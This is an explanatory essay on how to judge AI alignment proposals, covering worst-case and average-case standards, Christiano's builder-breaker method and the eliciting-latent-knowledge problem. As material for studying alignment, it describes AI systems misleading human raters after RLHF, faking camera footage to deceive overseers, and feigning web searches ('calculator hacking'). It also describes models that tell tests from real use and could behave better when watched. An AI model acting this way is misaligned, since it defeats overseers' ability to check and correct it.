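# How to judge alignment proposals that defeat easy counterexamples but not hard ones

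## What is a counterexample to an alignment proposal, and what makes one hard?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of this work consists of *alignment proposals*, which describe methods of training or checking an AI system to that end. For example, a proposal might be to train the model on human ratings of its answers, or to have a second model inspect each plan before the first one acts on it. Researchers judge proposals by running experiments and by looking for counterexamples. A *counterexample* is a consistent, specific situation in which someone follows the proposal and the result is still clearly bad.

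Many alignment proposals survive the obvious counterexamples but fail on a stranger one, and researchers disagree about how much such proposals are worth. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement is about standards. Two people can agree on everything a method does and still disagree about whether it works, because one wants it to work in every situation and the other wants it to fail rarely.

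### From an easy counterexample to a hard one

Suppose a company wants a model that answers questions correctly. Raters mark each answer right or wrong, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like those marked right. But the raters don't have time to check everything, so training favours answers that look right, whether or not they are. This is an *easy counterexample*, meaning that it needs almost no extra assumptions about the world or the AI. A proposal has to handle it to be taken seriously.

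It also happens in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models against automatic stand-ins for human ratings, then had people judge the output. The judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long text and ten to assess a computer program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

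The obvious fix is to give raters more time and better tools. A *hard counterexample* survives the obvious fixes because it adds a pessimistic assumption or supposes a more capable AI. In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. The AI understands the world better than its raters do, so some plan exists that gathers resources in ways no human would notice and uses them to show the cameras a faked scene that looks better than any real future. Watching the video for longer doesn't help, because nothing in it looks wrong. Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. A method has *partial robustness* if it handles some known counterexamples but not others, such as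 hurried raters but not faked cameras.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting models to reveal what they know, counts a failure as a counterexample only if the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better. The story of the failure also has to be consistent, which is harder to check than it sounds. Christiano checks by adding detail until he finds a contradiction or is satisfied that there isn't one. One of his own stories, about an AI that predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, failed this test because a computer can't simulate in that way a world that it is part of. He then found that the story was consistent if the AI merely used concepts lower-level or more alien than human ones.

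### Two standards

Under a *worst-case test*, a proposal fails if any plausible situation defeats it, so the same proposal must be safe in every plausible world. A much weaker requirement is that each plausible world has some safe proposal, which could differ from world to world. Meeting it would help only developers who already know which world they live in.

An *average-case test* scores a proposal by how often it fails on a given distribution of situations. The proposal passes if its expected failure rate is below some tolerance, say one in ten thousand. A single counterexample is enough to fail a worst-case test, but it raises the average failure rate by at most the probability that the situation occurs. A situation that comes up once in a billion uses therefore adds at most one billionth. The severity of the failure affects the score only if the test weights failures by the harm they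 do.

OpenAI's testing is a good example of the average-case standard in current practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest error for one of the models, GPT-5.4, was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They could discover this error by comparing the forecast with the measured rate, but nobody can check an imagined failure against reality in the same way.

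The argument for the stricter standard starts from the size of the possible losses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. If a few failures account for nearly all of the harm, average performance is a poor measure of risk. The paper mentions commercial aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful.

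The two standards need not conflict if they apply to different decisions. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines the stakes as low when no single decision matters much and the developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens. Average performance is enough in that case. The choice of standard therefore depends largely on whether an AI system could do something irreversible before anyone corrected it, and people who disagree about that will often disagree about which standard to use.

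### Worst over what?

"Worst case" means little unless we specify what can vary. There are at least four possibilities, and people arguing about alignment often switch between them.

The simplest is the input. With the model already trained, one can ask for the single request on which it behaves worst.

A second is the strategy of an adversary, who studies the defence and plans around it, perhaps over many steps. The adversary may be a user or the AI itself. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines ten clever people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions are disastrous, the AI will probably find one that the ten people miss, because it is not choosing at random.

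Training can also have more than one outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two question-answering components, one that reports what the model knows and one that reports what a human observer would believe. Both give identical answers on every training example, so a developer may end up with either. But Shlegeris stresses that the training process, unlike an unaligned AI, is not trying to defeat the developer. If half of the models that training might find are aligned, the developer has an even chance of getting one. The risk from training therefore depends on how common the bad models are, whereas the risk from an adversary depends on whether any usable gap exists. Shlegeris admits confusing the two until a day before writing the post.

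Last, there are the ways the world could be: how fast AI improves, whether companies and governments coordinate, and what concepts neural networks end up using. Researchers often make pessimistic assumptions about these to choose a problem to work on, rather than to predict what will happen. Shlegeris compares this to cryptographers assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. They assume this, even though they don't believe it's usually true, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening.

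The right answer to the complaint "that's far-fetched" therefore depends on why someone raised the counterexample. If the worry is about an adversary, a far-fetched counterexample still counts unless the bad option is too hard to find. If the worry is about training, the right response is to argue about how common bad models are. Someone who assumes a pessimistic world for the sake of generality can agree that the counterexample is far-fetched and still use it.

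An average also depends on what it is taken over. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states an "average case" principle about estimating what neural networks do, where the average is over random instances of a network architecture. This is very different from a failure rate over users' requests.

### Two senses of "hard"

People call a counterexample hard for two reasons, and the reasons pull in opposite directions.

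Sometimes a counterexample needs a further pessimistic assumption. For example, the AI with alien concepts breaks a method only if networks come to represent the world in terms that people cannot map onto their own. Each added assumption can only make the counterexample less likely. If a proposal's defenders have forced its critics to rely on four unlikely assumptions instead of one, they have probably made real progress, even though the proposal still fails the worst-case test.

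Other counterexamples require only a more capable AI, not unusual bad luck. The faked cameras require a system that understands the world better than the people rating its plans. That becomes more likely as AI improves, so a counterexample that seems far-fetched now may be realistic in a few years. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning and little time to find another.

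Many counterexamples are hard in both senses at once. The camera story also assumes that the AI searches widely for whatever scores best, and that a fiction can get the top score. It helps to ask of each assumption whether it becomes more or less likely as models improve. The answer also affects how much an experiment can show. An experiment that finds no failure in today's models is some evidence against a pessimistic assumption about how networks learn, but much weaker evidence against a failure that requires a more capable model than those tested.

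### How far a clean test goes

Even for failures that today's models could produce, passing every trial only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. So if no failures occur, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

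In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost life or limb to a vascular injury. Depending on the report, that result was compatible with a true rate of such injuries of 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

Even a low failure rate matters for AI because deployed models are used so often. A rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million uses, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. Lowering the ceiling on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. The ceiling is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero, but a clean test cannot distinguish zero from a very low rate. Kaur (2026) calculates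 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that does harm once in 10,000 prompts will pass a 520-prompt test without a failure about 95% of the time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their much larger samples, since a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a million.

Testing is still useful, and Kaur argues against people who conclude otherwise. If the harm would occur in 1% of prompts, 299 independent prompts keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. But it is easy to overlook that the prompts must be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond similarly to them. With groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

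The other limitation is that the bound holds only for the distribution tested, however large the sample. In Kaur's extreme but valid example, all the failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples and that real use almost always falls in. The test will find no failures, and the deployed system will fail nearly every time. An attacker tries to create a similar situation by steering use towards the failures. A model that recognises tests could have a similar effect if it behaves better during them, because the measured failure rate would then describe only its behaviour in tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

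A proposal can also fail in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Developers can often fix a known problem, so they may care more about the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) shows how to put an upper bound on that chance. The bound remains valid even if developers check it after every trial and stop once it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. But the trials must be drawn from the distribution of real use, or from one that differs from it in a known way, and the bound doesn't cover counterexamples that require a future model or a future attacker.

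### Five standards of satisfaction

The worst-case and average-case tests are not the only places to draw a line. In a comment on Christiano's *My research methodology*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out five standards that someone might demand of an alignment scheme before being satisfied with it:

1. **Naive.** There is a story about how the scheme works. Kokotajlo expected many AI labs to stop here.
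2. **Typical-case.** People have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome. Kokotajlo expected this of the better labs.
3. **Worst-case.** People have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. **Ordinary paranoia.** They cannot think of any way that is even logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset.** In addition, they can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from premises that are concrete and each very likely to be true.

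Kokotajlo placed Christiano at the third standard and then asked what "plausible" means. A loose enough reading turns the third standard into the fourth, and a strict enough one moves it back towards the second. Christiano replied that the third and fourth are not very different. They lie on a spectrum, and nobody needs to choose a point on it in advance, because the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible as the work goes on, until it is obviously not going to happen. He saw the fifth standard as a further stopping point. After a long time without finding a failure story, researchers can ask why there seem to be none and try to turn the answer into an argument. He also expected experiments to be replacing more and more of the theory by then.

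The second standard is weaker than its name suggests. A scheme with a 40% chance of catastrophe would meet it, because failure would not be the most likely outcome, but any average-case test with a sensible tolerance would reject that scheme. A scheme's place on the scale also depends partly on who has searched for failures, how hard they searched, and what they found.

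## Should one imagined failure be enough to reject a proposal?

Paul Christiano treats one plausible failure as enough to reject a proposal, at least when he is deciding what to work on next. In *My research methodology* he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails. If the story holds, he changes or replaces the algorithm. The failure can be that the algorithm leads to an "egregiously misaligned" AI, meaning one that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. It can also be that the algorithm is uncompetitive, since developers who use a safe but weak method may lose out to those who don't.

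He gave more detail in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He usually writes a few lines of pseudocode that a neural network might end up running, invents a simple world in which that code performs well, and adds an assumption about training that fits the known facts. A typical one is that training can find the simplest program that reaches a given score. He then cuts the story down to the least that still ends in disaster and designs an algorithm for that case alone. Checking whether one algorithm handles all the earlier cases comes last, and he called that step mostly a formality at that stage. (His group later made the same alternation into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".)

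### Three algorithms and how each fails

Christiano starts with human ratings of predicted videos, an approach that fails in the story of the faked cameras. An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. In *iterated amplification*, one version of this idea, people answer hard questions with help from an AI, developers train a better AI on those answers, and the cycle repeats.

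In the story against amplification, an AI learns how the world works by training on an enormous amount of video. This training is a far larger search than any the AI can do while running, and it produces too many intermediate results to store, so nobody can break it into pieces for assistants to check. But the resulting model makes valuable predictions about things no camera shows, such as what code a particular computer is running. Developers fall behind if they refuse to use these predictions, but if they use them, they may get a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras. The assistants can't warn anyone because they have no access to the facts about what happens off camera.

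Christiano's next candidate was *imitative generalization*. Instead of letting training pick any model that predicts the video, developers search for a description of the world that a person can understand. A good description is one that the person finds believable and that also lets the person predict the video. If z is the description and D the data, the search looks for the z that maximizes

log P(z) + log P(D | z),

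where the first term measures how believable the description is and the second how well it predicts.

Suppose that the best description is about atoms, and that a person can read the video data straight off the atoms of the computer that stores it. The second term is then already at its maximum. Adding a statement h about things people care about, such as which atoms make up a person, changes the score by log P(h | z), which is never positive. If the person gives h a one-in-ten chance of being true, the score falls by about 2.3 (in natural logarithms), and the second term cannot rise to offset this. So the search favours leaving out the facts that the raters need.

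Christiano found the atom-by-atom story inconsistent and then repaired it. The argument needs only concepts that predict well and that people don't share, and these don't have to be atoms. The inconsistency was in a detail of the story, so it was little evidence that the algorithm could withstand the argument. He thought there were many obvious ways to address the repaired story, and that it defeated only the most obvious versions of imitative generalization.

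### Why let a story decide?

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how both change with scale. Christiano wanted an algorithm that works however those facts turn out. He also thought this goal might make the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one failure story is often quicker than measuring how an algorithm behaves. Researchers can also focus on cases that are easy to reason about, since the algorithm is supposed to work even in simple or extreme cases.

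One commenter on the essay objected to both of these advantages, arguing that it takes time to establish that an algorithm survives every plausible story, and that solutions often work on toy cases and then fail in practice. The method is therefore faster at rejecting algorithms than at accepting them. Christiano would probably not dispute this, since he expected at best some convincing arguments and several years of failing to find a counterexample, rather than a proof of safety.

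He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. In the interview he said 50-50, and he expected to know by the end of 2022 if the theoretical work wasn't making progress. He was optimistic partly because he thought researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. If every algorithm failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into one simple case that shows what makes alignment hard, and he would count that as a success too.

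Christiano estimated at least an even chance that nothing would pass the test. If every available option fails, researchers have a reason to keep looking, but a company can't use the test to choose among those options in the meantime. Christiano also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel, and he expected the practical work to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude even if someone found a really good algorithm on paper.

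Christiano defended a worst-case test for egregious misalignment by comparing it to a failure in which unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Careless code may well do this, but it seems like well-written code should prevent it regardless of the mathematical facts about compression. In the comments, he also considered a comparison to a bridge that stands under every possible load, which nobody asks for, and his gut reaction was "why would that be possible?" He added that few failures are so clearly different from what the designer wants that one can hope to exclude them entirely. On this view, the worst-case test is much better suited to deliberate deception by an AI than to ordinary mistakes.

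### Blocking an attack or removing an assumption

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a similar standard from computer security. The term "security mindset" comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail in for live ants, and realizing that the company would send a tube of ants to anyone he named. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) divides this habit of thought into an easier half and a harder half.

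The easier half, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer worries that someone will steal the password file, so she hides it. Then she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. She could even hide seven keys in seven places. If each key had an independent 10% chance of leaking, the chance of all seven leaking would be one in ten million. But the chances aren't independent, because an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven.

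The harder half is to ask which assumptions the argument for safety depends on, and to get rid of as many as possible. The standard solution for passwords is to store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. (A sensible designer hides the file anyway, in case the hash turns out to be broken.)

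Yudkowsky applied this in a conversation about an AI that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would improve that fast. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess how fast it would improve. The system could measure its own improvement and, past some limit, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it.

Under this approach, the probability of a failure story matters less than the assumption the story exposes. This seems right when removing the assumption takes little effort, as with password hashing. When removing it is difficult, or nobody knows how, developers still have to estimate the probability that the assumption is false. Nobody has found a comparable way to remove the assumption that an AI's concepts will resemble ours. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky treats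 the mindset as most important for very novel systems, whose builders have no established practices to follow.

Schneier himself warns in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that worst-case thinking creates its own kind of blindness. He recalls a conference where speakers described their nightmare scenarios, and he said his was that people would keep talking about theirs.

### How convincing does a story have to be?

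Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked Christiano's method but asked how to tell when a story was convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. He gave a difficult case for the method: around 2016, people were already pointing out that iterated amplification seemed unable to translate between two languages using people who knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later argument against amplification mostly stated this objection more clearly and generally. If so, it is unclear what had changed to make the objection convincing.

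Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, and that amplification had probably always had such stories. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He added that there is no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

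We learn more about the method from this exchange than from its official description. A single story was enough for Christiano to say that amplification was unfinished, but he kept working on it until he gradually came to believe that small repairs wouldn't fix the problem. That was a judgement about the algorithm, and he couldn't have reached it from any definition of "plausible". The word's vagueness therefore does less harm than it seems to, provided that "rejected" means "not yet a solution". It would do much more harm if someone used the same low bar to decide which research to stop funding.

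A related complaint is that the imagined AIs are unrealistic, because no real network will simulate atoms or deduce theorems from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, among many other kinds. He doubted that a technique that fails on a simple version of such reasoning would work on a complicated one, and he knew of no proposal that works because cognition is messy. A bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand in every part.

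I think this reply is good against an appeal to complexity alone, but weaker against someone who says that real networks share a specific helpful feature, e.g. that training on human writing gives them roughly human concepts. The simplified model leaves that feature out, so its failure may not carry over to real networks. Christiano's method allows for this argument, because when he gets stuck, he is willing to add an assumption about the world and throw out the stories that contradict it. But someone then has to test the assumption empirically.

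*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a harsher version of the complaint against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. It says their book relies on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables, to predict that advanced AI will kill everyone. A story can reveal a hole in a design without being evidence for such a prediction, just as a structural engineer can ask what happens if a particular bolt fails without thinking that it will. The complaint does apply when someone moves from "we can't rule this out" to "this will probably happen" without further argument.

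### Designs that search for their own flaws

The faked-camera story works because the AI searches a huge number of plans for the one people will rate highest. Alex Turner argues that this search is a feature of the AI's design, and that many famous counterexamples depend on it. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) call this design "grader-optimization", in which one part of the system proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part.

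Suppose an AI considers several equally good plans, and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed. The grader will overrate the top-rated plan by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations if there are three plans, and nearly five if there are a million. This tendency to overrate the highest-rated option is called the *optimizer's curse*. Real graders are probably worse, because their errors needn't follow a normal curve. If the grader vastly overrates one plan in a million, a thorough search will select that plan.

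Turner and Baker illustrate the alternative with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike while they are young. As the first child gets cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's ratings, and eventually he finds a string of scribbles on a blackboard for which his model of her outputs a rating of ten million. The second child has no reason to look for the scribbles.

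In the follow-up, *Alignment allows nonrobust decision influences*, Turner explains why the second child's values needn't be flawless. He describes valuing candy as having thousands of small habits of thought, such as reaching for candy on seeing it. A person who loses a few of these habits still values candy. An AI that valued diamonds in this way could predict that dwelling on a plan designed to trick it would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would avoid the plan. If Turner is right, the existence of some input that would fool an AI is a counterexample only to designs that search for such inputs.

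Shah replied that the problem returns when developers try to instil the values. They might accidentally reward an AI for producing *pictures* of diamonds, and it would then use all its intelligence to pursue pictures. Turner's point about missing habits doesn't help here, because the AI has acquired the wrong value rather than an incomplete version of the right one. Shah wanted to compare errors in a grader with errors in instilled values, and he thought Turner had examined only the grader. Turner did sketch how one might produce a diamond-valuing AI, by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, but he said the sketch had real open questions.

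Turner's argument weakens Christiano's first story a lot, because the algorithm in that story explicitly searches for plans that look good to people. It weakens the third story, about imitative generalization, much less, because that method goes wrong while developers are choosing a description of the world, before any AI is trying to please anyone.

Quintin Pope objected more broadly in 2023 that alignment is not much like computer security, so the intuitions of security experts are a poor guide to it. In security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, does not adapt to defeat the developers. Pope concluded that a technique producing an AI with human-compatible values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution. He also pointed out that machine learning tolerates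 changes that would break a cryptographic system. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network, or add together the weight changes from two separate rounds of training, and the result often still works.

Yudkowsky's dialogue, written six years earlier, gives a partial answer. He imagines a system that accepts about 10^2,400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Random inputs would never hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the system might find one quickly. He says the optimization matters, not the presence of an adversary, because any process that selects strongly for unusual states can reach the rare bad ones. *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* adds that one false assumption can put a developer in an adversarial situation. For example, developers might remove dangerous material from the training data but leave an obvious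 gap. A sufficiently clever model may work out what is missing, and the developers will then want it to be less clever.

Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, but he and Shlegeris seem to be right that the training process isn't one. Whether 99% is good enough, though, depends on whether developers can detect the failures. If each training run independently had a 1% chance of producing a dangerous AI that nobody could detect, the chance of at least one would pass 50% after 69 runs. If developers could recognize the bad runs and discard them, the same failure rate would hardly matter.

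### A method that fails its worst case and works anyway

The *simplex method* is a famous example from computer science of a method that stayed in use despite a counterexample that should have ruled it out. It solves *linear programs*, which are problems of finding the best value of some quantity subject to limits that are all straight-line relationships, such as finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. The limits enclose a many-sided solid, and if there is a best value, it occurs at one of the corners. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges that improve the quantity until no edge does. A *pivot rule* determines which edge to take when several would help.

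In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs on which this walk is extremely long. In a two-dimensional example, the goal is to make x₂ as large as possible within the limits 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4. The four corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1). One edge leads straight from the first corner to the last, where x₂ is largest. But a walk the other way round visits every corner and also improves at every step, with x₂ rising from 0 to 1/4 to 3/4 to 1.

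The same construction in d dimensions has 2d limits but 2^d corners, and some improving walk still visits every corner. In 50 dimensions, that walk takes about 10^15 steps, or roughly 36 years at a million steps per second. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice the number of steps grows only about in proportion to the size of the problem.

Theorists first tried averaging over random linear programs. They got good bounds in the 1970s and 1980s, but random programs look nothing like the ones that people actually solve. Spielman and Teng (2004), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. An adversary chooses the worst input it can, and then nature adds a little random noise to every number in it. If T(x) is the number of steps on input x, g is random noise and σ is its size, then

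- the worst case is max over x of T(x);
- the smoothed case is max over x of the average over g of T(x + σg).

Spielman and Teng showed that for a version of the simplex method, the smoothed number of steps is at most polynomial in the problem size and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. The best bound that Bach and colleagues report grows as σ^(−1/2), so making the noise a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times larger. The usual interpretation is that bad inputs exist, but almost any small change to one stops it from being bad.

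Bach and colleagues don't think smoothed analysis fully explains why the simplex method is fast. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries of Klee and Minty's example, one common pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps. Smoothed analysis also seems to predict that less precise data would help, but software manuals recommend as much precision as possible. In one real problem, independent changes of 0.1% to some of the numbers made the old solution violate a constraint by 150% on average, so those numbers can't have been independent noise.

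They propose studying real software first, including the small numerical tolerances programmers build into it, and only then choosing the mathematical assumptions. Under assumptions chosen this way, they prove that a version of the simplex method runs in polynomial time.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, discuss the result. The disproof means that no pivot rule can guarantee the simplex method a reasonably short walk from every starting corner. Yet the method remains an essential part of all linear programming software, even though other algorithms have had polynomial worst-case guarantees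 for decades. Rejecting it in 1972 because of a correct counterexample would have meant losing one of the most useful algorithms.

### Could AI training escape in the same way?

Random noise would remove these failures only if they were brittle. Some probably are, such as a jailbreak that stops working when the user changes a few characters. Pope's examples of networks that survive rough treatment also suggest that many random disturbances do little harm. But Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two question-answering components, one that answers truthfully and one that repeats what a human would believe. Noise in the training examples won't separate them as long as people can still see everything relevant, because both will still give the same answers. The structure behind this failure survives the noise, much as Klee and Minty's example does when its zeros stay zero.

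It also matters whether the adversary chooses before or after the noise arrives. In smoothed analysis, the adversary commits to an input *before* the noise arrives. An AI that searches for plans can observe the world, including any accidents, and then choose. The relevant quantity becomes the average over g of the max over x of T(x + σg). An adversary who is free to pick any x can subtract the noise in advance, which restores the original worst case. Turner's argument matters here because an AI that isn't searching for plans that fool its overseers doesn't choose adversarially after seeing the noise, although a malicious user does. FAR AI (2023), in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, points out that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to attack, so excellent average performance doesn't eliminate bad inputs.

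The simplex method also fails harmlessly, because the user notices when a run takes too long, stops it and tries another algorithm. The stakes are low in Christiano's sense, so we can judge the method by its average performance. We can't judge a system this way if it fails by making everything look fine, because the user wouldn't know to stop it.

People had used the simplex method for decades before anyone explained why it was fast, so they knew what typical problems looked like and could check the theory against them. Even so, Bach and colleagues mention users who worry that the method will slow down in new applications. Developers have a similar record of current models' everyday mistakes, and they could use that record to form assumptions about training, as Bach and colleagues recommend. They have no such record for systems that understand the world better than the people checking them,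 and most of Christiano's stories are about those systems.

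## How were partial solutions judged in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge?

In early 2022 Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, paid people for partial solutions to an alignment problem. Because the problem concerned AI systems that understand more than their overseers, the judges had no record of real failures to consult. They had to decide which of many unsuccessful proposals were better by thinking about how each one failed.

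*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers can't see.

### The vault and its camera

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The owner doesn't know how to operate the devices, so an AI does it. The main part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

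Some action sequences look good on camera only because they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the false picture in some way, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. The model therefore already contains the information the owner needs, and the difficulty is extracting it.

The natural method is to add a second output to the model, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The owner trains the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in situations people can't follow.

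But both kinds of question-answerer described earlier would do perfectly in this training. The truthful one, a *direct translator*, finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond. The other, a *human simulator*, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
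| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a false picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, and people would label that case wrongly, so adding it to the training data would favour the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip, because even perfect labels give the AI no reason to prefer the truth. Real training probably isn't a coin flip, since it tends to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that training would favour the direct translator, but wanted an argument that it always would.

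### The builder and the breaker

They describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker, which goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the good reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
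5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible, for example by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction.

If the case holds up, the builder needs a new proposal. As in Christiano's earlier method, the burden of proof is on the builder. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* says the builder has to show that the failure is impossible.

In the usual test case, the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a network of variables with probabilities attached, in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. *Inference* means calculating, from some evidence, how likely each value of every other variable is. A person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator then has to search those points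 for the diamond.

The breaker has to describe an unambiguous failure, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is a bad example, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. The best evidence of latent knowledge is that the model correctly predicts an event's effects while answering that the event didn't happen. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and left the final decision to human judgement. They thought this was good enough for the time being because every existing proposal failed so plainly. A proposal whose only failures were debatable would already be a very promising step.

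The breaker can also win on cost, by showing that a proposal needs much more computation than training the AI without it.

### Better labels

The builder's first improvement is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the training answers based on what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets a training question wrong, but the direct translator gets it right.

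The breaker responds with a more thorough human simulator, which checks for every weakness a person could have thought of and makes no unnecessary mistakes in training. It fails later, when the AI uses something humans don't know, such as a fact about transistors that lets innocent-looking activity corrupt the computer's memory.

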